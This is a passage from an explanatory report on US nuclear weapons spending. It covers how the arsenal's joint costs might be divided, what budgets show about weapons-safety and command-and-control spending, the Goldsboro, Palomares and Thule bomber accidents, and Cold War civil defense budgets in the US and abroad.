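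The CBO's total has almost doubled from the $494 billion it projected for 2019 to 2028. Part of the increase is due to inflation and part to timing, since each new projection drops two early years and adds two later ones, when more of the new submarines and missiles are in production. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $98 billion for nuclear weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026). The Pentagon's part rose 15 percent from the previous year's request, mostly because programs were moving into full production (Liang, *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*, 2026). The Columbia-class submarine alone would take $16.1 billion, up from $9.6 billion.

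A rising cost may reveal little about how a government views the danger, as with Sentinel, the missile that is to replace the 50-year-old land-based Minuteman III. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the program to cost $78 billion. In 2024 a review that the law required after large overruns put it at $141 billion, an increase of 81 percent after inflation. Most of the recent growth came from rebuilding silos and launch centers and from the changeover between missiles. Dividing Sentinel's cost by the lives it was meant to save would have shown the government's implied value per life rising by 81 percent in four years, although officials had not come to value lives more or to fear Russia more. The CBO's $946 billion includes only part of this increase. According to *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026), the Pentagon was still preparing to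 re-certify the program for development on December 5, 2026.

### Deterrence as the benefit

Supporters count this money as spending against catastrophe because they believe the arsenal prevents two kinds of war. The first is a nuclear attack on the United States. An attacker could not destroy the submarines hidden at sea and would expect them to destroy it in return, so it would have nothing to gain by attacking. The second is a large conventional war between nuclear powers, which both sides have reason to avoid because the losing side might turn to its nuclear weapons.

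The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, relied on this second benefit, noting that the absence of war between great powers had coincided with a "dramatic and sustained reduction" in deaths from war around the world. Officials still treat deterrence as the foundation of national defense. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* quotes Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, telling a hearing in April 2026 that the country was "just going to have to swallow" the cost of new weapons to maintain deterrence.

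The arsenal would not have to prevent many wars to be worth its cost. About 400,000 Americans died in the Second World War. At $13 million per life, that is a loss of $5.2 trillion, so spending $95 billion a year breaks even if it prevents one such war every 55 years. The two world wars began 25 years apart. To break even against a nuclear attack that would kill 10 million Americans, the arsenal would have to lower the annual probability of the attack by about 0.073 percentage points, or 1 in 1,370. If the United States could not retaliate and its rivals kept their weapons, the risk could plausibly rise by more than that.

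### The arsenal as a source of the danger

The opposing case is that nuclear weapons create much of the risk they are supposed to prevent. A statistical study, *Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era* (2022), describes deterrence as a gamble with an "inescapable inherent risk". Deterrence succeeds only if, for as long as the weapons exist, conventional wars do not escalate, terrorists do not obtain a weapon, false alarms and technical faults do not lead to a launch, and leaders respond to threats as the theory expects. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* points out that a leader whose own position or power is at risk might see not launching as the worse choice.

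If deterrence fails, the arsenal adds to the death toll. Burr (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes an official Cold War estimate that an American counterattack on the Soviet Union and its communist allies would kill 71 million people at once and 196 million within 30 days, out of a population of 952 million. The estimate leaves out deaths in the United States and deaths from what Our World in Data's *Nuclear weapons* calls the most serious consequence of a nuclear war, a worldwide famine after smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight.

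Critics add that one country's weapons give others a reason to build more. The administration justified its 2027 budget with the phrase "Peace through Atomic Strength". Greg Mello, who directs the disarmament organization Los Alamos Study Group, replied that this would not work. He pointed to the arms control treaties that the United States had left or allowed to expire, and to its investment in new kinds of weapons.

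Both sides could be right if nuclear weapons make world wars less frequent but far more deadly. The Second World War killed some 70 million people. If the world's nuclear weapons together lower the annual chance of a conventional war that deadly by one percentage point, they save 700,000 lives a year in expectation. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, the weapons would cancel that benefit by creating an annual chance of such a war of only about 0.014 percent, or one in 7,100. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.05 percent a year for a nuclear war that kills over a tenth of humanity implies at least 400,000 expected deaths a year. On these numbers, nobody can be confident even that nuclear weapons save lives on balance.

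The US budget pays only for US weapons. If the United States disarmed alone, it would lose its ability to retaliate while Russia and China kept their arsenals. The case for keeping an American deterrent is therefore stronger than the case for having nuclear weapons in the world at all, and many people who want every country to disarm would not want the United States to go first. The two cases are still connected, because other countries built some of their weapons in response to American ones.

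### Why nobody can count the wars deterred

An enemy may not attack because it fears retaliation or because it never wanted to attack, and an outside observer sees the same peace in both cases. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by comparing patients who took a drug with others who did not, but there is no history since 1945 without nuclear weapons to use as a comparison.

The long peace between great powers is weaker evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war than it seems. If the chance of a great-power war without nuclear weapons were 1 in 50 each year, there would still be about a 20 percent chance of having none in the 81 years since 1945, so the peace could be partly luck. Even if the risk has fallen, nuclear weapons are only one possible cause. Trade, alliances and the memory of two world wars may also have made leaders more careful.

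*Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era* finds that the rate of war deaths since 1945 is similar to that of many earlier periods. The paper presents a more rigorous version of the best-known statistical argument for deterrence, a bar chart of war deaths as a share of world population since 1600. Versions of the chart have circulated among defense officials since the 1990s, and one appeared in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. Its bar for the years after 1945 is strikingly short, but the chart adds up all the deaths in each period, and the periods differ in length. The bars for the 17th, 18th and 19th centuries cover 100 years each, while those for the 20th century cover much less. If wars killed 0.02 percent of the population every year, a 100-year bar would show 2 percent and a 50-year bar 1 percent, even though war was equally deadly in both periods.

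This removes an argument for deterrence without showing that deterrence fails. No count of war deaths can show how many people would have died if nuclear weapons had not existed, and the number could be higher or lower. Historians can sometimes learn from archives why a leader held back in a crisis. For example, fear of nuclear war plainly restrained both sides in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But that crisis began because the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, so it is hard to count simply as a war that nuclear weapons prevented.

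The size of the arsenal also gives little indication of how many wars its builders expected it to prevent, because it was far larger than at least two senior officials thought necessary. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, believed that the equivalent of 720 warheads on submarines would deter the Soviet Union, when the United States had already deployed almost six times as many. In 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought that 400 megatons would soon be enough, when the stockpile held almost 17,000.

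Schwartz attributes much of the excess to competition between the military services. The Army, for instance, wanted nuclear weapons because the Air Force was getting a growing share of the budget. Mistakes also contributed. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered planners to prepare to destroy 70 percent of the Soviet industry needed for economic recovery. They misread this as 70 percent of every individual factory, an error that nobody noticed for years and that raised the stated requirement by perhaps several thousand weapons.

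Voters seem to have cared little about the price. Paul Warnke, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Carter, said that Americans saw nuclear arms as an insurance policy and "didn't care about paying the premium". People who would have approved almost any amount may have valued protection very highly, but the amount spent does not measure how highly, because it reflects what the armed services asked for and what the weapons cost.

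Burke's and McNamara's estimates also help in judging the marginal effect of the spending. If 720 warheads were enough, the thousands beyond them added very little deterrence.

### Three ways to divide a joint cost

Even if everyone agreed on how much the arsenal lowers the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, its cost would be a joint cost, because the same weapons also protect allies, discourage large conventional wars and give the government influence abroad. The arsenal supports jobs too. William Weida, an economist on the Brookings team, argued in 1998 that some construction at the weapons laboratories seemed intended only to keep people employed there, which the Energy Department denied. The $2.4 billion request for naval reactors in 2027 also has more than one purpose. Williams (2026) testified to the House Armed Services Committee that the reactor program both projects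 American power across the oceans and protects the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

The CBO faces this problem with two bombers, the old B-52 and the new B-21, which can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. It assigned 25 percent of their cost to the nuclear mission after talking to their operators and looking at how the Air Force organizes its fleet. Counting them in full would raise the ten-year cost of nuclear bombers from $65 billion to $149 billion, which implies that the two aircraft together cost about $112 billion over that period. It would also raise the total for nuclear forces to $1,040 billion. The CBO counts only half the cost of warning satellites in low orbit, because they can also help to guide missile defenses.

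Accountants and economists have three main ways to divide such a cost. The stand-alone cost of a purpose is what the government would spend if it pursued only that purpose. The incremental cost is what the government would save by dropping that purpose and keeping the others. A proportional share splits the total cost according to some measure of use, such as flying hours or the number of aircraft assigned to each mission.

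The three methods can give very different answers. Take the $112 billion for the two bombers, and suppose that a fleet for nuclear missions alone would cost $80 billion and one for conventional missions alone would cost $100 billion (both invented figures).

| Method | Nuclear mission | Conventional mission | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone cost | $80 billion | $100 billion | $180 billion |
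| Proportional share (25% and 75%) | $28 billion | $84 billion | $112 billion |
| Incremental cost | $12 billion | $32 billion | $44 billion |

Stand-alone costs add up to more than the government spends because they include the shared costs twice, while incremental costs add up to less because they omit them. The $68 billion missing from the bottom row pays for things the Air Force would need for either mission, such as airframes and engines. Only the proportional shares add up to the actual bill, but nothing about the bombers makes a 25 percent share more correct than 20 or 40 percent.

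The right method depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to drop a mission should look at the incremental cost, since that is what it would save. This can be a negligible part of the total. The Pentagon asked for only $22.3 million in 2027 to certify the F-35 fighter for carrying nuclear bombs, a tiny fraction of what the aircraft costs. The stand-alone cost is useful as a ceiling, because no purpose should be charged more than it would cost on its own. Proportional shares are mainly useful for making the accounts add up.

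The choice of method can matter even more for the arsenal as a whole. If Burke was right that submarines are enough to deter an attack on the United States, the stand-alone cost of that deterrence might include the submarines, the weapons laboratories, and the command and warning systems. In the CBO's projection, these cost $575 billion over ten years, or about $58 billion a year, before overruns, though a smaller arsenal would probably need less from the laboratories. The incremental cost could be close to zero if the government would keep the same weapons anyway to protect its allies in Europe and Asia. By the same reasoning, protecting those allies would add almost nothing to the cost of deterring an attack on the United States.

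### One budget and three prices

Suppose a nuclear attack would kill 10 million Americans and the arsenal lowers the annual probability of one by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. The arsenal then saves an expected 5,000 American lives a year. The table covers three cases, in which 100, 50 or 10 percent of the $95 billion is counted as spending to prevent such an attack.

| Share of the cost | Annual cost | Implied value per life | Break-even cut in annual probability |
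|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $95 billion | $19 million | 0.073 points (1 in 1,370) |
| 50% | $47.5 billion | $9.5 million | 0.037 points (1 in 2,740) |
| 10% | $9.5 billion | $1.9 million | 0.0073 points (1 in 13,700) |

If the full cost is counted, the government seems to pay about 50% more per life saved than the $13 million regulators use. If half is counted, the arsenal looks like reasonable value, and if a tenth is counted, it looks like a bargain. Only the share of the cost changes between rows, while the weapons, the danger and the number of lives saved stay the same. Each share is defensible, depending on what one thinks the arsenal is for.

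The uncertainty about probability adds to this. If the true cut in probability could be ten times larger or smaller than 0.05 points, the implied value per life could be anywhere from $190,000 to $190 million, which is compatible with almost any view of how the government values lives. This range also leaves out the possibility that the arsenal makes a nuclear attack more likely, in which case there are no lives saved to divide the cost by.

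The bottom row assigns nine-tenths of the arsenal's cost to other purposes, which must then produce benefits worth $85.5 billion a year. The row therefore does not show that the arsenal is worth having. Using the 10 percent share alone to argue that deterrence is cheap leaves out most of the cost.

### Comparisons that survive, and one that does not

To decide whether to keep the whole arsenal, one can add up everything it achieves, subtract the harm it risks, and compare the result with the full $95 billion. This is still very hard, because the wars it prevents can't be observed. But the cost has to be divided among the arsenal's purposes only when someone wants to know how much is spent against one particular risk.

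Decisions about adding to the arsenal are easier to analyze, because the extra cost is clear. Liang reports that Robert Kadlec, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear deterrence, told Congress in April 2026 that the Navy might buy three more Columbia-class submarines. The 12 boats now planned will cost $146.4 billion to build, so three more at the same average price would cost about $37 billion. If an attack would kill 10 million Americans, the extra boats would cover their construction cost by lowering its probability by a total of 0.028 percentage points over their service life. Any other benefits would lower that figure. Nobody can measure such a small effect, but an analyst can at least ask specifically what 15 submarines would deter that 12 would not.

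Programs with one main purpose also allow a fairly direct comparison between cost and risk, but a budget's label is not enough to identify them. For example, the administration requested $85.8 billion for missile defense in 2027, nearly as much as for nuclear weapons, but only $17.9 billion was for Golden Dome. Much of the rest would replace shorter-range interceptors that American forces had fired in the war with Iran. Comparing the whole sum with the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States would overstate the cost of preventing one by several times.

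The arsenal's cost cannot be divided among its purposes, but the total is an upper bound on what the United States spends on the arsenal to prevent nuclear attack. By the CBO's count, that total is about $95 billion a year. If the arsenal lowers the annual chance of losing 10 million Americans by more than 0.073 percentage points, it is worth its cost even if it does nothing else. The bound limits only what the government pays, not how much it values prevention. Someone who buys a bundle for $95 billion presumably thinks the whole bundle is worth at least that much, but might consider one item in it worthless, or might have paid $500 billion for that item alone.

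The CBO has used much the same rules since 2013, so its estimates can be compared over time even if one disputes its choice to count 25 percent of bomber costs as nuclear. By those estimates, nuclear forces grew from 3.9 percent of defense funding in 2014 to 7.4 percent in 2025. A larger share does not necessarily mean that the government sees a greater danger, because cost overruns like those on the Sentinel missile can also raise it.

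These difficulties make the whole defense budget unsuitable as the price of one risk. The administration requested $1.54 trillion for national defense in 2027, about 16 times the yearly cost of nuclear forces. Dividing that by the 5,000 lives in the example gives $308 million per life. No official has ever proposed that price, which mostly reflects the cost of soldiers' pay, aircraft carriers and wars abroad. Using it as a precedent for spending on another catastrophe could justify 16 times as much as using the full cost of the arsenal, and 160 times as much as using the 10 percent share, with no new evidence about either danger.

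## Spending on nuclear weapons safety and command and control

The United States spends part of its nuclear weapons budget on preventing disasters with its own weapons. A bomb could fall from a damaged aircraft, a thief or an ally could seize one, an officer could fire a missile without an order, or a president could order an attack because of a false alarm. The share of the budget spent on prevention might indicate how seriously a government takes these risks, and critics often judge AI companies by the same measure. The share is hard to calculate for nuclear weapons, however, and some of the most useful safeguards cost very little.

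Safety also competes with readiness. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) calls this the always/never dilemma, because a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise. Every lock added to prevent an accident is another part that could fail in a war. A 1959 study by Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

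### What each safeguard guards against

In a nuclear weapon, ordinary high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium and has to go off in a timed pattern to squeeze the core evenly. A fire or a bullet would usually set off the explosive at a single point. A weapon is one-point safe if such a single-point detonation has at most a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT.

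*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001), a history by the engineer who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, describes how this standard became stricter in 1968. Weapon designers had found a case in which an explosion starting at one point had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. Multiplying that by a guessed 1 in 1,000 chance that the explosion would start there gave one in a million, which still met the limit. The new rule applied the limit to an explosion starting at any point, so the result no longer depended on the guess.

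One-point safety does not stop the ordinary explosive from scattering plutonium. Insensitive high explosives reduce that danger because fire and impact are much less likely to set them off. A third group of features protects against stray electricity, which could arm a bomb during a crash. A "strong link" is a switch that closes only when it receives a particular pattern of pulses, which a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. A "weak link" is a part that fails early in a fire, making the weapon inoperable before the strong link fails.

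Permissive action links (PALs) are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone opens them with a numerical code. President Kennedy ordered them for all US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). In an attached memo, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, expected the locks to give "probably decisive protection" against a psychotic individual and to deter soldiers from using a weapon without permission in a crisis. The locks could not reliably stop a group or a foreign power that seized a weapon and had time to work on it. Stevens recalls that a Sandia employee later found a way to pick an early version.

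The two-person rule requires a second authorized person to be present whenever someone handles a weapon or carries out a launch procedure. It guards against one disturbed or disloyal person, but not against two who act together or against a genuine order based on a mistake. Early-warning satellites and radars help prevent such mistakes by letting officers check whether an apparent attack is real. Secure communications carry genuine orders and make false ones harder to send.

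### What the budgets record

Published budgets usually combine warning and communications under "command and control". NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, describes the "targeting and control" part of the Brookings team's long-run total as money for command, control, communications and intelligence. Brookings' *Estimated 1998 Spending on U.S. Nuclear Weapons and Weapons-Related Programs* gives a figure for 1998 alone, and the CBO has published several ten-year projections, including one for 2021 to 2030 that Arms Control Today (2021) reported.

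| Period | Command and control | Total nuclear spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1996 (Brookings, 1996 dollars) | $831 billion | $5,821 billion | 14% |
| 1998 (Brookings) | $6.0 billion | $35.1 billion | 17% |
| 2017–2026 (CBO) | $58 billion | $400 billion | 15% |
| 2021–2030 (CBO) | $94 billion | $635 billion | 15% |
| 2025–2034 (CBO, modernization only) | $79 billion | $946 billion | 8% |

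The last row is lower because CBO (2025) put the cost of operating existing systems in a different category. The other rows are surprisingly close, given that Brookings counted missile defense and cleanup while CBO did not.

This 15 percent pays for choosing targets and sending launch orders as well as for preventing mistakes, so it is not purely a safety budget. CBO describes the systems as a way to issue commands to nuclear forces and to "detect incoming attacks or rule out false alarms". The same equipment can serve both purposes. For example, a radio link that survives a nuclear strike makes it easier to fight a nuclear war, but it also gives a president less reason to launch on the first warning, because he or she can expect to be able to order retaliation after an attack. Early warning can also increase the danger, because it makes it possible to launch before enemy missiles land, and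 therefore to launch in response to a false alarm.

None of these counts lists weapon safety separately. The cost of a safer switch or explosive is part of the cost of designing and building the warhead. The CBO's categories do not divide the budget of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the warheads, into safety and other work. Brookings' 1998 estimate includes "safeguards and security" in a $968 million line that also covers intelligence, arms control technology and nonproliferation. Schwartz comes closest to a total, saying that 86 percent of the money went on launch systems, defenses and control, which ensured that the weapons could be fired on command and would not go off without a valid order. That figure is far too broad because it includes the bombers and missiles themselves.

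The best available estimate is a range, which the table gives by applying three sets of assumptions to the 1998 budget. The percentages in the first two rows are illustrative because no official source breaks down the budget this way.

| Share counted as safety | Command and control | Safeguards line | Total | Share of $35.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of command and control, 25% of the safeguards line | $0.60 billion | $0.24 billion | $0.84 billion | 2% |
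| Half of each | $3.00 billion | $0.48 billion | $3.48 billion | 10% |
| All of both | $6.00 billion | $0.97 billion | $6.97 billion | 20% |

The calculation leaves out safety features inside warheads and the pay of guards at military bases, which fall under other headings. It also leaves out defenses against nuclear attack, such as air defenses and shelters, because they protect against an enemy's weapons and not against accidents with American ones. A range of 2 to 20 percent is too wide to show whether the government neglected safety or spent generously on it.

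### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

Accidents are a better test because they revealed specific dangers that officials could then choose to fix. In the 1960s the Air Force kept B-52 bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Three of these bombers crashed in well-documented accidents.

In January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew members died, and two bombs, each with a yield of several megatons, fell out as the plane broke up. The breakup pulled the safety pins from the first bomb, its parachute opened, and it began to arm itself as if the crew had dropped it on a target. Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, later wrote that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms did not work in the air and that the breakup had defeated two more,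 according to the Lincoln Daily News (2013). Jones described the fourth as "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch".

That switch stayed in the "safe" position and prevented a nuclear explosion. The second bomb makes it hard to argue that the system worked, even though the point of having several safeguards is that some may fail. That bomb fell without its parachute, so the early steps of the arming sequence did not finish, but the impact turned its switch to "armed". The impact also damaged the switch's contacts, which would have had to be intact for the bomb to explode. The safeguard that prevented the first bomb from exploding had thus failed in the second, and the National Security Archive notes that this kind of switch had failed in other incidents too.

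In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft near Palomares, Spain, killing seven of the eleven people on the two planes. The high explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Another bomb sank in the Mediterranean, and the Navy did not recover it until April. In January 1968 a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and the explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion.

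The Thule bomber was partly a safeguard. The Air Force kept a B-52 over the early-warning radar there so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been destroyed in an attack or had only lost contact. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents with US nuclear weapons, argues that backup systems like this can create new ways to fail. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and the bomber at once, much as they would have in a Soviet attack. Spending on these flights would presumably count as spending to prevent a mistaken launch, even though the flights also put hydrogen bombs above the radar.

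After the Goldsboro accident, crews dug down 50 feet but did not find part of one bomb, and the Air Force bought an easement that lets it control digging at the site. At Palomares, the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. The recovery at Thule took four months. Stevens's history does not give the cost of this work. In any case, cleanup is a cost of past accidents, and including it in the safety share would make a government look more careful after each accident that caused contamination.

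### How long the fixes waited

The pins came out in the Goldsboro crash because lanyards connected them to the aircraft. Kits for a modification called Alt 197, which removed the lanyards, were available before the crash, but the Air Force had not yet installed them in these bombs. General Thomas Power, the head of the bomber force, had complained about the lanyards in 1959, mainly because he wanted a more convenient arrangement. After the crash, the military took all bombs of this type out of service until technicians had modified them. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that such changes reached the weapons promptly, and the next safety review might come years later.

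The flights continued for seven more years. The military cut them back after the Palomares accident and ended them only after the one at Thule (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). In 1958, eight years before Palomares, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned that a crash could set off a bomb's explosive, scatter plutonium and force an evacuation.

Electrical safety took longer. A few years after the Goldsboro accident, Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's California site, wrote a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". One of his main pieces of evidence was that Sandia had many more people checking whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Managers withdrew the memo and kept one copy on file. In February 1968, about a month after the Thule accident, Sandia held what Stevens believes was its first management review of nuclear safety. He then received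 about half a dozen engineers and two years of funding, on the understanding that the group would disband if it could not make weapons safer by orders of magnitude.

The strong-link and weak-link design became standard for new weapons around 1972. The first bomb with most of the safety improvements reached production in late 1977, more than 16 years after the Goldsboro accident.

Older bombs were still on alert in November 1974, when Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the government proposing that it retire or modify seven types of weapon and replace four more. Until that was done, he recommended keeping them on alert only for missions that national security absolutely required. Some of his colleagues had already objected that modifying weapons would suggest that Sandia's earlier work was imperfect and would take money from new research. The government responded with several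 years of studies. In 1979 the Pentagon endorsed the goal but accepted only two of the proposed modification programs, and said the work must not interfere with producing new weapons. Four types that experts had marked for urgent attention, including the B53 bomb and the Nike Hercules air-defense missile, were still a concern in a Sandia review that covered the program through 1986.

Senior officials defended the delay partly by arguing that no weapon had ever detonated by accident. That record is weak evidence of safety, because even if the annual chance of an accidental detonation had been 1 percent, the chance of getting through 30 years without one would have been about 74 percent. A 1 percent annual chance of losing 100,000 people is an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year, or $13 billion if lives are valued at $13 million each.

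Spending responded to danger to some extent. The near-miss at Goldsboro sped up a modification that was already under way, and the two crashes that scattered plutonium, in Spain and Greenland, led to a dedicated safety staff. But a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Maryland in January 1964, and a B-58 carrying them burned on the ground in Indiana that December. Stevens, who worked at Sandia at the time, recalls no particular concern among its weapon designers after the Indiana fire. The Spain and Greenland crashes contaminated foreign soil and drew worldwide press coverage, which probably helps explain the stronger response to them.

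### Cheap fixes

Some of the fixes cost very little, despite the long delays. Code locks for all the NATO weapons required an extra appropriation of about $23 million, and Wiesner expected technicians to finish installing them by August 1964. That is about $250 million in today's prices, or $120 million in 1996 dollars, which is 0.12 percent of what the United States spent on nuclear weapons in an average year. At $13 million per life, the locks would justify their cost by saving 19 people in expectation. If an unauthorized explosion would kill 100,000 people, the locks would have to lower its probability by only about 1 in 5,200 over their service life.

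Stevens's group of six engineers would have cost even less, about $600,000 a year at a generous $100,000 each for salary and overhead, though building their designs into weapons cost much more. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who set stricter limits on the probability of accidental detonation in 1968, understood from the laboratories that meeting them would not add to the cost of developing weapons. The old limit was one in a million, with no indication of whether it applied to each weapon, each year or the whole stockpile. Walske worried that if it applied to each of 10,000 weapons, the national risk would be about 1 in 100. He lowered the limit for normal storage and handling to one in a billion over each weapon's lifetime, or about 1 in 100,000 for the same stockpile. For a weapon in a crash or fire, the limit was one in a million per accident.

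Ending the airborne alert probably saved money. Stevens understood that the alert's high and rising cost was one reason for cutting it back after Palomares, since missiles in silos and submarines could do the same job. Keeping hydrogen bombs out of the air did more to prevent another accident like the one at Thule than any new switch, but a safety budget would not include that decision. If safety's share of the budget is small, that may therefore be because the best measures were cheap.

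Some safety improvements did have drawbacks. From 1968 to 1970, Sandia and Los Alamos studied a bomb strong enough to survive a crash or fire without its explosive going off. It would have been several inches wider and proportionally heavier, and Stevens thought the Air Force would probably reject it. In the late 1970s, the Livermore laboratory blamed the new electrical safety system for making the B77 bomb too expensive. The government canceled the B77 in December 1977. Later reviews, however, attributed its cost to the large number of new technologies in the design.

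Readiness was often the greater obstacle to safety. The B61-5, the first bomb with most of the new safety features, was to be carried by F-4 fighters on ground alert in Europe. The F-4 could not send the pulse pattern that closed one of the bomb's two safety switches, so the Air Force had required a bypass on the outside of the bomb. It wanted ground crews to set the bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it set throughout the alert. Sandia objected that stray voltages in F-4s had recently caused several incidents, including one that operated a bomb's safety component, but the Air Force's rules won approval. A safety budget would therefore have included the cost of a safeguard that was bypassed on those aircraft.

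## Cold War civil defense: what governments spent per person

Civil defense protects a population from the effects of an attack with shelters, evacuation plans and warning systems. Its budgets are easier to compare with lives saved than nuclear arsenal budgets are, because a fallout shelter has few uses besides keeping people alive. For most of the Cold War, the US government spent less than $1 per person a year on civil defense, compared with more than $200 on the armed forces. Yet in 1964 Pentagon analysts found that fallout shelters were the best first purchase for a country that wanted to limit its losses in a nuclear war.

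### What Congress granted

President Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration during the Korean War. In March 1951 the agency asked Congress for $403 million, about $2.60 per American, as the first installment of a $3 billion program. Congress granted $31.75 million, or 20 cents per American, according to *American Civil Defense 1945–1984* (1986), a history by Blanchard, a planner at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

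By then the war had begun to stabilize and the alarm in Washington had faded. The appropriations committees also thought that states and towns should pay for shelters and stockpiles, and the agency argued its case badly. It wanted $250 million of the money for shelters. When the House committee asked how it had arrived at such a round number, an official replied that it seemed a good first start, and nobody could say how many lives the spending would save.

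The agency's director, Millard Caldwell, had also guessed that a complete system would cost $300 billion, nearly a year's national output. Opponents came to treat that sum as the minimum that would be useful, which made a few million dollars look pointless. The agency asked for the same $250 million in each of the next two years. Truman approved requests of more than $1.5 billion over three years, and Congress granted about a tenth of that.

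The table uses Blanchard's budget figures, except for 1986, which comes from the Los Angeles Times (1986). The last column adjusts for consumer prices.

| Budget | Requested | Granted | Per person | Per person, today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request, 1951 | $403 million | $32 million | $0.20 | $2.60 |
| Eisenhower's first term, yearly average | – | $65 million | $0.40 | $4.80 |
| Kennedy's extra request, 1961 | $208 million | $208 million | $1.13 | $12 |
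| Johnson's first year | $358 million | $105 million | $0.55 | $5.80 |
| Johnson's last year | $77 million | $61 million | $0.30 | $2.80 |
| Reagan, fiscal 1983 | $252 million | $148 million | $0.63 | $2.10 |
| Reagan, fiscal 1986 | – | $131 million | $0.55 | $1.60 |

After inflation, the federal government spent less per person on civil defense in 1986 than Congress had reluctantly approved in 1951. These figures exclude state and local spending, which the CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* put at $80 million a year when federal spending was about $140 million. But from the early 1970s, the federal money also paid for preparations against floods, storms and other peacetime disasters, so part of it served both purposes.

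### The Gaither report and Kennedy's shelters

The largest plan came in 1957. The civil defense agency had proposed a $32 billion shelter system, and President Eisenhower appointed a panel chaired by H. Rowan Gaither to study it. More than 90 people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the panel's report, usually called the Gaither Report. The panel soon widened its study to all of national defense and gave first priority to missiles and bombers. But it also recommended spending $25 billion over several years on fallout shelters, because it had found no other defense "likely to save more lives for the same money." It expected the shelters to prevent nearly half the casualties of a nuclear war.

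The $25 billion came to $145 per American, or $29 a year if the government spread it over five years. War Room, the online journal of the Army War College, converts it to $229 billion in 2020 dollars. Leo Hoegh, the civil defense chief, defended a $22.5 billion version before the National Security Council in 1958, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*. He compared it with the $40 billion the country spent on its military every year. Eisenhower refused because he wanted a balanced budget and feared that a large program would spoil his attempts to ease tensions with the Soviet Union.

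Kennedy chose the much cheaper approach of using existing buildings rather than digging new shelters. His administration surveyed them for basements and inner rooms that would block radiation, then marked these areas and stocked them with food and water. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Congress granted the full $207.6 million he requested for this, the first civil defense request it had not cut since the Second World War. By November 1963 surveyors had found 110 million spaces, more than twice as many as they expected. Owners had approved 70 million for use, enough for over a third of the population, but only 14 million had supplies.

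The government next planned to pay for new shelter space where existing buildings offered too little. Kennedy asked for $695 million in 1962, partly to subsidize shelters in schools, hospitals and other nonprofit buildings. Congress did not authorize the subsidies, and it gave the rest of the program about half as much money as the year before. Both the amounts requested and the amounts approved then fell almost every year until the 1970s. By 1972 the government had stopped stocking shelters and planned to do such work only in a crisis.

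President Reagan tried to reverse the decline in 1982 with a seven-year, $4.2 billion plan. It would have cost about $2.50 per person a year, or $8 in today's prices, still less than Kennedy got in 1961. The plan relied on "crisis relocation," moving people out of cities in the days before an attack. The House Appropriations Committee wrote that it favored more civil defense but did not believe this plan would work, and Congress provided $148 million of the $252 million requested for the first year. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* complained that a few years later Reagan's own budget office proposed only $119 million of the $285 million FEMA had requested.

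### Switzerland, the Soviet Union and the Nordic countries

In 1986, the United States spent 55 cents per person on civil defense, the Soviet Union about $12 and Switzerland about $33, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Swiss government had adopted the principle in 1971 that every inhabitant should have a place in a shelter. According to *Swiss Civil Defense*, an American column that holds up the program as a model, the government considered evacuation impractical and wanted protection against nuclear blackmail and accidents as well as war. Switzerland now has about 9 million shelter places, roughly one for each resident.

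The Soviet figure is much less certain. The CIA's *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs* put annual spending at more than 150 million rubles but less than two or three times that amount, which is under 2 rubles per person and 1 to 2 percent of Soviet defense spending. According to NZPA's *Big budget for Soviet shelters*, the Pentagon's civil defense chief said in 1976 that the Soviets were spending more than $1 billion a year, ten times the American budget. Blanchard cites a later CIA estimate that matching the Soviet effort would cost the United States $3 billion.

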